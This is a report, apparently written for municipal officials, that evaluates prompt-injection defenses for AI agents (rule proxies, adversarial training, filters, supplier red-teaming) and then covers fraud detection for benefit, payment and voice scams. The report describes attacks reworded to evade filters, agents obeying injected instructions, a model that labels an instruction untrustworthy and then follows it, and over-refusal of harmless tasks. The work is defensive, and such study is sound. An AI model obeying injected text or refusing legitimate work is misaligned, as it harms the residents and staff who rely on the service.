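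| Task group | Attack success, no defense | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

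The last two columns show how many of the users' tasks the agent completed during the standard attack. Progent cut mean attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack averaged 2.6%. That low figure may reflect a weak attack, because its gentler wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey it. The workspace tasks lower all three averages, since no attack worked there even without a defense. For the other two groups, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

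With Progent, the agent also completed 40% fewer tasks, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. In the workspace group, Progent halved the number of completed tasks without preventing any successful attacks. Shi and colleagues saw no comparable loss of usefulness with GPT-4o, so the small model may have written poor rules.

Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that makes agent-security tools based on similar principles, but they call the result a single small-scale data point. They also say that an attack optimized by computer, or one that uses only permitted actions, could still succeed.

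Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a broader test with ten defenses and five models. Another AI model rewrote each attack over six rounds, and its only feedback was how often earlier versions had succeeded. The table shows the range across the five models on AgentDojo tasks. The last column shows the drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Defense | Success of the rewritten attacks | Loss in completed tasks |
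|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% to 52.4% | None |
| Progent | 0.5% to 7.7% | 4 to 11 percentage points |
| CaMeL | 0.0% to 1.8% | 25 to 51 percentage points |

These results support the idea that fixed rules outside the model are harder to get around than filters. However, Progent's true rates may be somewhat higher, because Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a version that used a cheaper model to write its rules.

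Progent reduced task completion much more on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, such as shopping and managing software projects. The share of completed tasks fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with one model and from 36.7% to 1.7% with another. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on these tasks because it needs extensive rules for each kind of work, but they cite an earlier study in which CaMeL completed none of them.

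Attacks also worked better when users gave vague instructions. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, the standard attack succeeded 43.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task. The rate was 63.9% when some details came from a document, and 87.5% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, although this last figure comes from only 24 test cases.

### Rules for a city's agents

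City services may be able to avoid much of this cost, because many of them do the same few things all day. The invented city could write the permit agent's rules once, by hand, without a model to draft them or the extra model calls. Shi and colleagues found that handwritten rules could reduce attack success on ASB to 0%. The permit agent might need only these:

- Allow it to read an application that the logged-in resident filed.
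- Allow it to add a record to that application.
- Allow a refund of up to $200 to the original card if the resident has withdrawn the application.
- Block everything else.

The staff assistant can't have such a short list, because employees use it for many kinds of work. They can make attacks harder by giving it narrower tasks, such as "summarize this email" instead of "deal with this email". The city could also let the assistant save drafts that only the employee can send.

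A city that buys a finished product may be unable to change how its agent works. Progent can run without changes to the agent, as a proxy, which is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. But a proxy can't control built-in tools whose calls bypass it. Before buying, the city should ask the supplier which tools those are and whether they can be switched off.

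## Adversarial training and input filters

Fixed rules limit what a manipulated AI can do, but not what it tells people. Two other defenses are meant to keep an attacker's text from influencing the model's answer. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Filters are separate programs that check text before the model reads it or the model's output before anyone receives it.

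### Training against the worst attack

Researchers first used adversarial training on image recognition models, which tiny changes to a picture can fool. The goal is to find

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over a of L(θ, x, a) ]

Here θ (theta) is the set of internal numbers that training adjusts in the model. The variable x is an ordinary task, such as checking a permit application, and a is an attack that someone adds to it. The loss, L, rises as the model's answer gets worse. The inner max selects the attack that does the most damage to the current model. The outer min adjusts the model so that even the worst attacks do little damage on average.

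Suppose a model obeys one wording of an attack 2% of the time, a second 5% and a third 60%. Adversarial training concentrates on the third, because training on all three equally would use most of the examples on wordings that rarely work. Once the model resists the third wording, developers search for the one that now works most often.

With text, nobody can find the worst attack exactly, because a program can't change a word by a tiny fraction as it can a pixel, and the possible wordings are practically endless. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe three ways to get close:

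- **Gradients:** A program uses the target model's internal calculations to choose words. Even the fastest methods take about a minute of processor time per example.
- **Reinforcement learning:** A second model learns to attack by receiving a reward for each success. This produces strong attacks but costs too much for almost anyone outside the leading AI companies.
- **Search:** An existing model proposes several wordings, a judge model scores how well each one worked, and the best guide the next round.

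Chen and colleagues chose search because thousands of these requests can run at the same time.

### One permit application as a training example

Each training example needs an ordinary task, an attack, a good answer and a bad answer. If a city used SecPO's method on permit applications, one example might come about like this:

1. The trainer starts with the instruction "List the missing documents" and a fence application that lacks a site plan. The instruction goes into a part of the input for trusted text, and the application goes into a part for untrusted text.
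2. The original model reads the clean application and answers that the site plan is missing. This becomes the preferred answer, so nobody has to write one.
3. The trainer takes an unrelated instruction, such as translating "fence" into Spanish, and adds it to the application. The original model's answer to that instruction alone, "cerca", becomes the rejected answer.
4. An attacker model rewrites the added text, for example to make the translation look like a required step in checking permits. A judge model scores each version from 1 to 10 by how far it gets the model in training to obey. SecPO tries 8 versions in each of 30 rounds and keeps the best of the 240.
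5. The model in training reads the application with the winning text in it. The trainer then adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely.

The added instruction can be harmless because the model is supposed to learn not to follow any instruction in the untrusted part of its input. SecPO's real training data is 19,157 everyday writing and question-answering tasks, not permits. The search tries 240 versions of the attack for each task, or about 4.6 million in total.

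Step 5 is called preference training. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

loss = −log σ(β(R − R₀))

R is the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's, under the model in training. R₀ is the same quantity for a fixed reference model. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model in training is kept to the reference. An example changes the model at half strength when R equals R₀, and at less strength as R rises above R₀. The choice of reference therefore determines when the model has learned enough from an example.

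### From Meta-SecAlign to SecOPD and SecPO

Meta-SecAlign, from 2025, was the best-defended openly available model before the two newer methods. Its training omits step 4 and uses attacks with fixed wording. The reference for training is the original model, given the same attacked application. Chen and colleagues consider this a poor standard because the original model is vulnerable to attacks.

Suppose the original model gives "cerca" four times the probability of the right answer when it reads the attacked application, but gives the right answer a million times the probability of "cerca" when it reads the clean one. After some training, the new model gives the right answer four times the probability of "cerca" even with the attack present. Meta-SecAlign's reference is the original model reading the attacked application, so the ratio has improved sixteenfold. With β = 0.1, the example now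 has only 43% of its maximum effect on training.

SecPO, published in October 2026, compares the new model with the original model reading the clean application, on the reasoning that an ideal model would answer an attacked application exactly as the original answers the clean one. The trainer always has the clean version, having added the attack to it. Measured against this reference, the new model is far behind, and the same example still trains it at 78% of full strength. SecPO also adds the search in step 4.

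SecOPD, from August 2026, changes what the training scores. A manipulated model often does both jobs and writes something like "The site plan is missing. Cerca." DPO compares whole answers, so it can't mark only the second half as wrong. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, let the model in training answer the attacked application in its own words and then score every token:

score = log(original model's probability, clean application) − log(new model's probability, attacked application)

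If the original model gives "missing" a probability of 90% and the new model gives it 80%, the score is +0.12, and training slightly raises the new model's probability for the word. If the original gives "cerca" 0.01% and the new model gives it 50%, the score is −8.5, and training strongly lowers that probability. Like Meta-SecAlign, SecOPD learns from attacks that don't adapt during training.

### Comparing the results

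Peng and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against SecOPD and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The highest rate against SecPO in a similar set of tests was 13.3%, but that figure comes from a different attack, so it can't be compared directly with SecOPD's 9.0%. The table compares the methods on the same attacks.

| Attack | Tries per case | Meta-SecAlign | SecOPD | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
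| PISmith | 10 | 94.0% | 9.0% | 1.8% |
| TAP | 800 | 90.1% | Not reported | 12.5% |
| Genetic search | 800 | 93.7% | 86.7% | 13.3% |

All figures are for Qwen3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, on 1,024 text tasks. An attack counts as successful if any of its tries works. Without a defense, each of the three attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time.

PISmith's 10 tries understate its strength because it first trains a separate attacker model against each defense. The training uses 100 examples with 15 attempts each, repeated 10 times, for a total of 15,000 practice attempts before the test begins. Genetic search has no such training but can refine its wording 800 times for each case.

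SecOPD resisted PISmith far better than it resisted genetic search, which succeeded almost ten times as often. PISmith was the strongest attack in Peng and colleagues' own evaluation, and its 9.0% success rate remained the worst case for about two months. A newer attack could likewise exceed SecPO's 13.3%.

Both of SecPO's changes seem to matter. Training Meta-SecAlign on the stronger attacks cut genetic search's success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and changing the reference cut it to 13.3%. Training SecOPD on the stronger attacks also cut the rate, from 86.7% to 34.4%.

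The results for agents are closer to what a city needs. With 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded on 7 tasks (8.8%) against SecPO, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Chen and colleagues also tested 481 cases in which the attacker's goal resembled the user's own task, as when an applicant tells the permit agent to report that a file is complete. Success fell from 55.1% to 12.3%. Although SecPO was trained only on typed text, it also blocked every attack written into an image, even after 1,600 tries, which is encouraging for a service that reads scanned pay slips.

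The attacks that still work tend to present an unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks from one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task, so a caseworker who checked only whether the work was done would have missed those attacks.

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on all three methods, so tests by other groups would make the results more convincing.

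### What the trained models lose, and what they don't cover

Neither SecPO nor SecOPD made the model noticeably less useful on average. SecPO averaged 89.1% on six general benchmarks, compared with 88.9% for the original model. On a different set of seven benchmarks, SecOPD and the original model both averaged 88.1%, while a version trained with one reward for each whole answer averaged 83.1%.

Average scores can still hide unusual failures. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved and SecOPD apparently didn't. Bad reasoning explained only 4. In 20 cases SecOPD drifted to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, in 10 it stopped too early, and in 12 its answer was right but the scoring software didn't recognize it. A city would want to know whether the model could also stop halfway through a permit summary.

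A more specific risk for cities is that the model might leave legitimate requests out of its summaries, such as a benefit applicant's request that the city call after 5 p.m. or reply in Spanish. Chen and colleagues trained SecPO to disregard instructions in untrusted text, which is different from reporting them without obeying them. Their tests don't settle whether the model would omit such requests, but an official could easily check with a few old letters.

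The training is also designed for cases where the user is honest and the attack is in the document. That fits permit and benefit intake, where the city's software gives the instructions and applicants supply the files, but not the resident chatbot, where an attacker types directly into the trusted part of the prompt. The training doesn't help when a document contains a false number either.

### RETA: checking each action against the task

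*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents RETA, a method that trains a model to reason about attacks in a short written check before each tool call. The model identifies any text in the latest document meant to redirect it, then determines whether the planned call would follow from the user's request alone. The request is a stable basis for the check because an attacker can't change it, however often they reword the document.

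He and colleagues also found a weakness in ordinary adversarial training. An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked. In a trial, its attacks clustered around two patterns, and training on them made the defended model more vulnerable to a different kind of attack, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore gives its attacker an extra reward for strategies that differ from earlier attacks.

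Six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. Each attack ran on only 40 cases, so these rates represent 7 and 9 successes in 240 runs. With Meta-SecAlign, the attacks succeeded 30 and 12 times. The difference on Qwen3-4B is substantial, but the difference of three on Llama-3.1-8B could be chance.

Meta-SecAlign's failure rate was 12.5% on Qwen3-4B but 94.0% in the Berkeley tests, because the models, tasks and attack budgets were different. For the same reason, RETA's 2.92% doesn't show that RETA is safer than SecPO.

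RETA slightly reduces usefulness. When there was no attack, one model completed one fewer of 97 tasks than its original version, and the other completed three fewer. The checks also take extra time. Some failures came from too much caution, such as refusing to use information the task required because it came from an outside document. In benefit intake, that could mean rejecting a correct rent amount because the applicant supplied it. In other cases, the model wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway, so a sensible written explanation doesn't prove that the action was safe.

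### Filters before and after the model

A city can add an input filter without retraining its supplier's model, even if it has no access to the model's internals. The filter is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each new text and blocks any that scores above a chosen cutoff. Some filters instead delete the suspicious sentences and pass the rest to the main model.

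Ma and colleagues also tested several filters in AutoDojo. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adapted ones through. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. With no defense, adapted attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still cut the rate by almost half.

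These filters learn what attacks look like, so an attacker can evade them by wording a request as an ordinary statement of fact. As in the tests without a defense, this works best when the user's instructions are vague. Adapted attacks succeeded against PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. Most of the twelve published defenses that researchers tested in 2025 also failed against adapted attacks.

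A filter can also look effective because the model behind it already resists the attack. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so a vendor who tested a useless filter with that model could report near-perfect protection. The city should also ask for the attack success rate with the filter switched off.

In AutoDojo, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the share of completed tasks by a quarter to a half because they also removed harmless text. He et al. saw no such loss when they put PIGuard in front of Qwen3-4B, perhaps because their version handled flagged text differently. But adapted attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time with the filter and 32.1% without it, so it gave no measurable protection there. Neither test showed strong protection with little loss of completed tasks.

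The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does with flagged text. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of the invented city's 15,000 yearly benefit applications. If it sends them to a caseworker, the caseworker has about three extra files to read each week. If it silently deletes the flagged passages, 150 families a year could have part of their application ignored.

Output filters check what the model produces. Google, among other measures, removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers. Such links are a risk because an attacker may get the model to put private data inside a web address, which sends the data to the attacker's server when someone opens it. The invented city could similarly limit its chatbot to showing phone numbers from a list that the city keeps separately from its website. This check would block the false rent-help number from the earlier example, even if the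 attacker had edited the page.

Combining an adversarially trained model with an input filter should help, but a city can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the two separate rates. Like backup suppliers, the model and filter may fail together, because harmless-looking wording that gets past one may well get past the other.

### What suppliers do

The largest known effort of this kind is OpenAI's. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model of the same name that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red can change a single file or tool response that another model will read, such as one search result. It tries several versions and submits the best. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and the other model earns a reward if it resists the attack and finishes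 its original task. Both models improve together, which keeps the other model from memorizing a fixed set of attacks.

GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers did, and it broke every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, and used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train each model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model at the time but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

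Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini on automatically generated attacks. SecurityWeek reported that in one email test, an adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Those models are old now, but the test shows how much a new version can change a city's exposure even if the city does nothing.

No city could match this work, and a city that buys a hosted AI platform usually can't retrain the model. Its main decision is which model to buy, and it has to rely on what suppliers disclose to make that choice.

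### Reading suppliers' figures

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but some disclose much more than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, describes the model as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give a success rate for these attacks, so a buyer has to look for one in the full card.

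Anthropic's cards have given more detail. The Opus 4.6 figures below come from VentureBeat, and the Fable 5 figure comes from an agency's summary of that model's card (Digital Applied, 2026).

| Model | Kind of work | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards |
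| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

The same model could therefore look perfect or alarming, depending on the kind of work it was tested on. Neither kind closely resembles reading pay slips, so the invented city should ask its supplier for test results on documents and email.

The success rate also depends on the number of attempts, and a buyer can't calculate the rate for one number of attempts from the rate for another. If each attempt on the screen had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 10 attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The actual rate was below 86% even after 200 attempts, presumably because attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

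A buyer also needs to know what an attack success rate measures. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked, the model is very resistant. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios.

Anthropic also tested a newer model, Opus 5, for prompt injection. It says another newer model, Mythos 5, got the best result so far on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside security company. Results from companies' own tests are hard to compare, but an outside benchmark can run the same attacks on several suppliers' models.

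High resistance may also come from refusing too much. Chen and colleagues tested several models on 60 harmless agent tasks. Opus 5 completed 42, GPT-5.5 completed 50, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 without any special training. Chen and colleagues attribute much of Opus 5's result to unnecessary refusals. A benefit service that refused one valid application in ten would create a lot of work for caseworkers, so the city should ask for usefulness figures measured on the same version and settings as the resistance figures.

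### When a city could train its own model

Computing costs are no longer the main obstacle. The full SecPO search took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a small model. Chen and colleagues then reused the attacks from that search to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B in 7 hours on 8 processors. At a hypothetical rental price of $4 per processor-hour, the second run would cost $224.

A city may not need to do that, because Chen and colleagues have released the trained model. A compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 32 GB of memory. It resisted every fixed attack in two benchmarks, neither of which included adaptive attacks.

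Finding staff to run the model is harder, as it is for any model on the city's own servers. They would have to make sure the city's software correctly marks which text is trusted, test the model on real cases, and repeat this work when they move to a newer one. If they also trained the model on permit files to improve its accuracy, they would have to check that the training hadn't made it less resistant to attack.

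Attackers can download an open model too. They could try 800 wordings on their own copy and send the city only the one that worked, so the city's logs would contain no failed attempts. They might do much the same with an account on a hosted service, but the supplier might notice the failed attempts.

Training an open model seems realistic for a large city that already runs one, has several engineers to maintain it and can test it on a few hundred closed cases. San Francisco might qualify if departments across the city adopt the model it is testing. The invented city has one employee for its whole AI platform. It would do better to choose a well-tested hosted model and have that employee work on limiting the model's permissions and on a filter that sends doubtful files to a caseworker.

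## Detecting fraud against AI-run services

A model that ignores every hidden instruction may still accept a forged pay slip, because the forgery contains only plausible names and numbers. Fraud detection looks for signs that an application, a caller or an action isn't genuine. The invented city has to monitor documents submitted at benefit intake, requests to change where it sends money, and its own permit agent's behavior.

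### Why most flags are wrong

A warning sign is useful if it is more common in fraudulent cases than in honest ones. Suppose 1% of benefit applications are fraudulent, and a detector flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and 5% of the honest ones. A flag is then 18 times as common among fraudulent applications as among honest ones, so it multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. The odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which means a flagged application has about a 15% chance of being fraudulent.

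Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 applications, about eight months' worth for the invented city, 100 are fraudulent and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest applications, and these errors are called false positives. Only 90 of the 585 flagged applications are therefore fraudulent.

The result depends heavily on how common fraud is:

| Fraudulent share of 10,000 applications | Flags | Fraudulent applications among them | Flags that are right |
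|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 509 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 3% | 755 | 270 | 36% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% |

A vendor that tests this detector on a set of files, half of them forged, can truthfully report that 95% of the detector's flags are correct. A city should ask what share of fraud the detector catches and what share of honest cases it flags, then use its own estimate of how common fraud is to recalculate how many flags would be correct.

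A second check can remove most of the false positives. Suppose the city compares each flagged pay slip with the employer's records, and this check catches 80% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If its errors are unrelated to the detector's, 72 fraudulent and about 25 honest applications fail both checks, so 74% of the applications still flagged are fraudulent. However, the city now misses 28 fraudulent applications, compared with 10 when it uses the detector alone.

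The improvement depends on the two checks being independent. People with irregular hours may have pay slips that the detector flags and that also disagree with the employer's records. If 30% of the 495 wrongly flagged applicants also failed the second check, about 149 would still be flagged, and only a third of the remaining flags would be correct.

If a full review takes an hour, reviewing all 585 flags would take 585 hours, or nearly four months for one full-time caseworker. If the second check takes five minutes, the city would spend 49 hours on those checks and 97 on full reviews, for a total of 146. That would save 439 hours and spare about 470 honest applicants an investigation, but it would miss 18 more frauds. At $50 an hour, the extra reviews needed to catch those 18 would cost about $1,220 per fraud. That isn't worth paying to stop a fraudulent $640 rent payment, but it might be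 for a larger claim.

### False applications and forged documents

Benefit intake systems can check applications for many warning signs, such as an account number that changes between pages, an employer that doesn't seem to exist, or one phone number on applications from unrelated households. A simple program then adds up points for the signs found. In the invented city, a shared phone number might be worth three points, a changing account number three, and a file edited after its issue date one. If each point doubles the odds of fraud, four points multiply them by 16. The city could send every application with four or more points to a caseworker and process the rest normally.

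People are not very good at spotting forgeries by eye. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave three experienced loan reviewers forged bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. AI coding agents had made 134 forgeries from 47 genuine documents by replacing names, addresses and account numbers, without changing the amounts or layout. Nobody told the reviewers that the files were altered. Only 14 of their 132 judgments (10.6%) cited something the agents had changed.

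The reviewers cited a real edit in 14 files, each time because numbers didn't match, and cited none in the other 31. The 14 were made up of 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves and 5 of the 78 that only contradicted another file. Some reviewers also thought that pages looked cropped or edited, but the genuine pages looked the same.

Software can easily compare numbers across files, a task people find tedious. In principle, it could have found a mismatch in 101 of the 132 files. But Ren and colleagues had the originals to compare with and knowingly left these mistakes in, whereas a careful forger would correct them. The study, from a fraud-detection company, included no genuine files, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers would have suspected an honest applicant.

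Detectors of AI-made images have trouble with documents too. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on photographed documents, such as receipts and tickets, that image models had redrawn. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of real images, the six caught between 5% and 59% of the AI-made documents. The best one caught 73% of AI-made pictures of ordinary scenes, so a vendor's results on ordinary photographs may not apply to pay slips.

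Part of the problem is that detectors commonly examine only the center of an image, but the evidence in a document is often concentrated in small areas, especially where the text is dense. Training detectors on documents narrowed the gap somewhat. If every fraudulent application in the earlier example contained such an image, the best detector would catch 59 of the 100 but also flag 495 honest ones, so 11% of its flags would be correct. It would probably find nothing in the PDFs that Ren and colleagues used, because no image model generated them.

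Fraudsters can adapt to all these checks. They can make the numbers agree, use another person's genuine documents, split a large claim into several small ones, or submit slightly different versions until one is accepted. Confirming the facts with their source is harder to defeat, whether or not the forger used AI. A caseworker can call the employer on a number the city found itself, or use official wage records where the law allows. Calling the employer can harm honest applicants, who may not want their employer to know they need help with rent, so the city should ask them first or offer another way to prove their income.

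### Requests to change a vendor's bank details

In payment-change fraud, a scammer poses as a city's contractor and asks for future payments to go to a new account. The contractor, the work and the invoice are usually real. Scammers email new wiring instructions or alter the instructions on an emailed invoice (Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, 2025).

Surfside Beach, South Carolina, lost about $545,000 this way, according to WFAE's *SC beach town loses $500,000 in phishing scam* (2026). The town paid on March 13, 2026, and staff learned in April that the contractor hadn't received the money. WWAY's *Surfside Beach says investigators traced $545K payment scam to contractor's side* reports that the mayor blames a breach at the contractor, which denies that anyone broke into its email. The town's insurer refused to cover legal fees or third-party claims (WFXB's *Insurance Will Not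 Cover Surfside Beach Cyber Incident*).

Laurens County in the same state sent $1,558,288 to a fraudulent account in four payments that began on December 29, 2025, according to Compliance Hub. Milwaukee sent $460,866 to scammers whose email had the right logo and signature but a slightly different address. The city recovered nearly all the money (FOX6 News' *Milwaukee recovers nearly $461K after fraud scheme targets city vendor*).

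The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, the wider category that includes these cases, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only 135 complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, mentioned AI. The true share is probably higher, because a victim can't tell whether a chatbot wrote a convincing email. Still, this fraud appears to work well without AI, so a city probably shouldn't rely on a detector of AI-written text to stop it.

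Better warning signs than missing paperwork include a sender's address that differs by one letter, a change to a vendor's bank details shortly before a large payment, and an account holder whose name isn't the vendor's. In Baltimore, the receiving bank flagged a payment because the name didn't match. The Baltimore Banner reports that city employees had broken no policy and that the person who requested the change had submitted all the proper documents. The city could have scored that request as low-risk, since the paperwork was complete.

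A score is a poor way to decide which changes to a vendor's bank details to check, because a scammer who controls the vendor's real mailbox writes from the correct address and may also answer a verification email. Surfside Beach had verified its change by email, according to the email security company Paubox. Paubox recommends calling a number from the signed contract or an existing record. The city should never use a number from the message that requests the change.

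Calling about every change is cheap. If the hypothetical city receives 12 change requests a month and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take 36 hours and cost $1,800 a year. Preventing one $123,000 loss every 68 years would cover that cost.

Scammers can also adapt to calls, such as by asking the city to update the vendor's phone number a few weeks before they ask it to pay a new account. The city therefore needs to call the old number to confirm any change of phone number. Scammers could also take over the vendor's phone line, but the FBI received only 971 complaints about hijacked mobile numbers in 2025.

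If a payment has already gone out, the city should call its bank immediately and then report the fraud to the FBI. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases and froze 58% of it, though victims may have reported these cases unusually quickly. In April 2025, a city in Oregon that had wired more than $6 million to a fraudster was lucky that the FBI had already reported the account to the receiving bank over another fraud. That bank questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled it.

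### Cloned voices

A scammer can also phone the finance office using a clone of the city manager's voice. Cloning a voice takes only seconds of recorded speech, and recordings of council meetings provide hours of it. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a report by a company that sells voice detectors, cites research in which listeners recognized current synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time. Those listeners presumably weren't rushing to make a payment, so busy finance staff may miss more fakes.

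Software detectors have a mixed record. When researchers tested openly available ones on fakes that had circulated in 2024, the detectors' AUC scores fell by about half. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so even an almost perfect detector that lost half its score would be close to guessing.

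Commercial detectors may do better, and an independent benchmark from the company Podonos makes them easier to compare. Podonos keeps the answers private so vendors can't train on them. In November the benchmark covered 28 systems, 18 of them commercial. But phone calls are harder for detectors to check than finished recordings. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detectors are designed for complete audio files, while a live call arrives piece by piece. Detectors have also had little testing on whispering, laughter and the newest voice generators.

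A finance office can use a detector's warning as a reason to hang up, but shouldn't treat the lack of a warning as proof of the caller's identity. An employee who gets an urgent payment request by phone can end the call and dial the manager's number from the staff directory. The benefit service's phone line needs the same callback rule, because a scammer could clone a resident's voice to redirect that person's rent assistance.

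### Abnormal actions by the city's own agent

Refund limits cap how much the city can lose through a manipulated agent, but an attacker may stay within them. The city can look for such fraud by comparing the agent's actions with its normal behavior. Signs include more refunds than usual, repeated failed requests, activity at odd hours, and many amounts just below the $200 approval limit.

The permit agent usually issues three refunds a day. If refunds are independent of one another, a standard formula, the Poisson distribution, gives a 1.2% chance of eight or more in a day. An alarm set at eight would therefore go off by chance about three times in 250 working days, which is tolerable. An alarm set at six would go off by chance about 21 times, and staff would probably start to ignore it.

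When the alarm sounds, the payment system could hold further refunds while the agent continues to answer questions. An employee then compares the refunds with the withdrawn applications. The cause may be an attack, a faulty model update or a storm that made people cancel their building plans. The city can hold the refunds before it knows the cause, since it can release legitimate ones an hour later.

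An attacker who knows about the alarm might add only one refund a day. Four refunds in a day are unremarkable, but the city expects 60 in 20 working days, and 80 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The city should therefore check monthly totals too. Comparing every refund with the permit database each night is better still, because it would catch even a single refund that got past the API's check for a withdrawn application.

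Benefit intake needs different signs of fraud. Five prepared payments to one account might be fraudulent, or the account might belong to a landlord with five tenants in the program. The staff assistant is harder to monitor because employees' work varies. An auditor may have a legitimate reason to open 300 files in a morning, so the monitoring software should compare each employee's use of the assistant with that person's history and current job.

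### Michigan's false accusations

In all three tasks, a person should check each flag. Michigan's experience shows the risk of letting flags lead directly to punishment. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's automated unemployment system, MiDAS, which did not use generative AI, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of the cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 more cases, in which the agency was reversing 47.5%. The error rate therefore varied between groups of cases, and the widely cited 93% shouldn't be applied to all of them.

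The completed review covered 62,784 cases against 49,910 people and led to $20.8 million in refunds. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) says the agency reversed 85% of the accusations. That is hard to reconcile with the 47.5% figure unless the 85% covers only some of the cases or the rate rose later. Either way, the state wrongly accused a very large number of people.

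State of Michigan (2022) acknowledges that people accused of fraud lost wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process. The state auditor found that the agency hadn't notified people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). They waited nearly nine years for a settlement (University of Michigan, 2024), which provided $20 million for about 3,200 people.

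Weak fraud controls are costly too. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the same agency later paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic. A city therefore can't avoid the problem by giving up on detection.

### Rotterdam's model and Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer one

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model that scored about 30,000 welfare recipients on 315 characteristics, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. The model added up the results of 500 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the previous ones. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, found that it gave higher scores to parents, women, young people and people who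 spoke little Dutch.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than picking people at random. If random checks found a problem in 10 of every 100 people, checks based on the model would find one in 15 of every 100, and investigators would check the other 85 needlessly. Some investigations included home visits, and the people selected couldn't get a meaningful explanation of why. The model's training data also included honest mistakes labelled as fraud.

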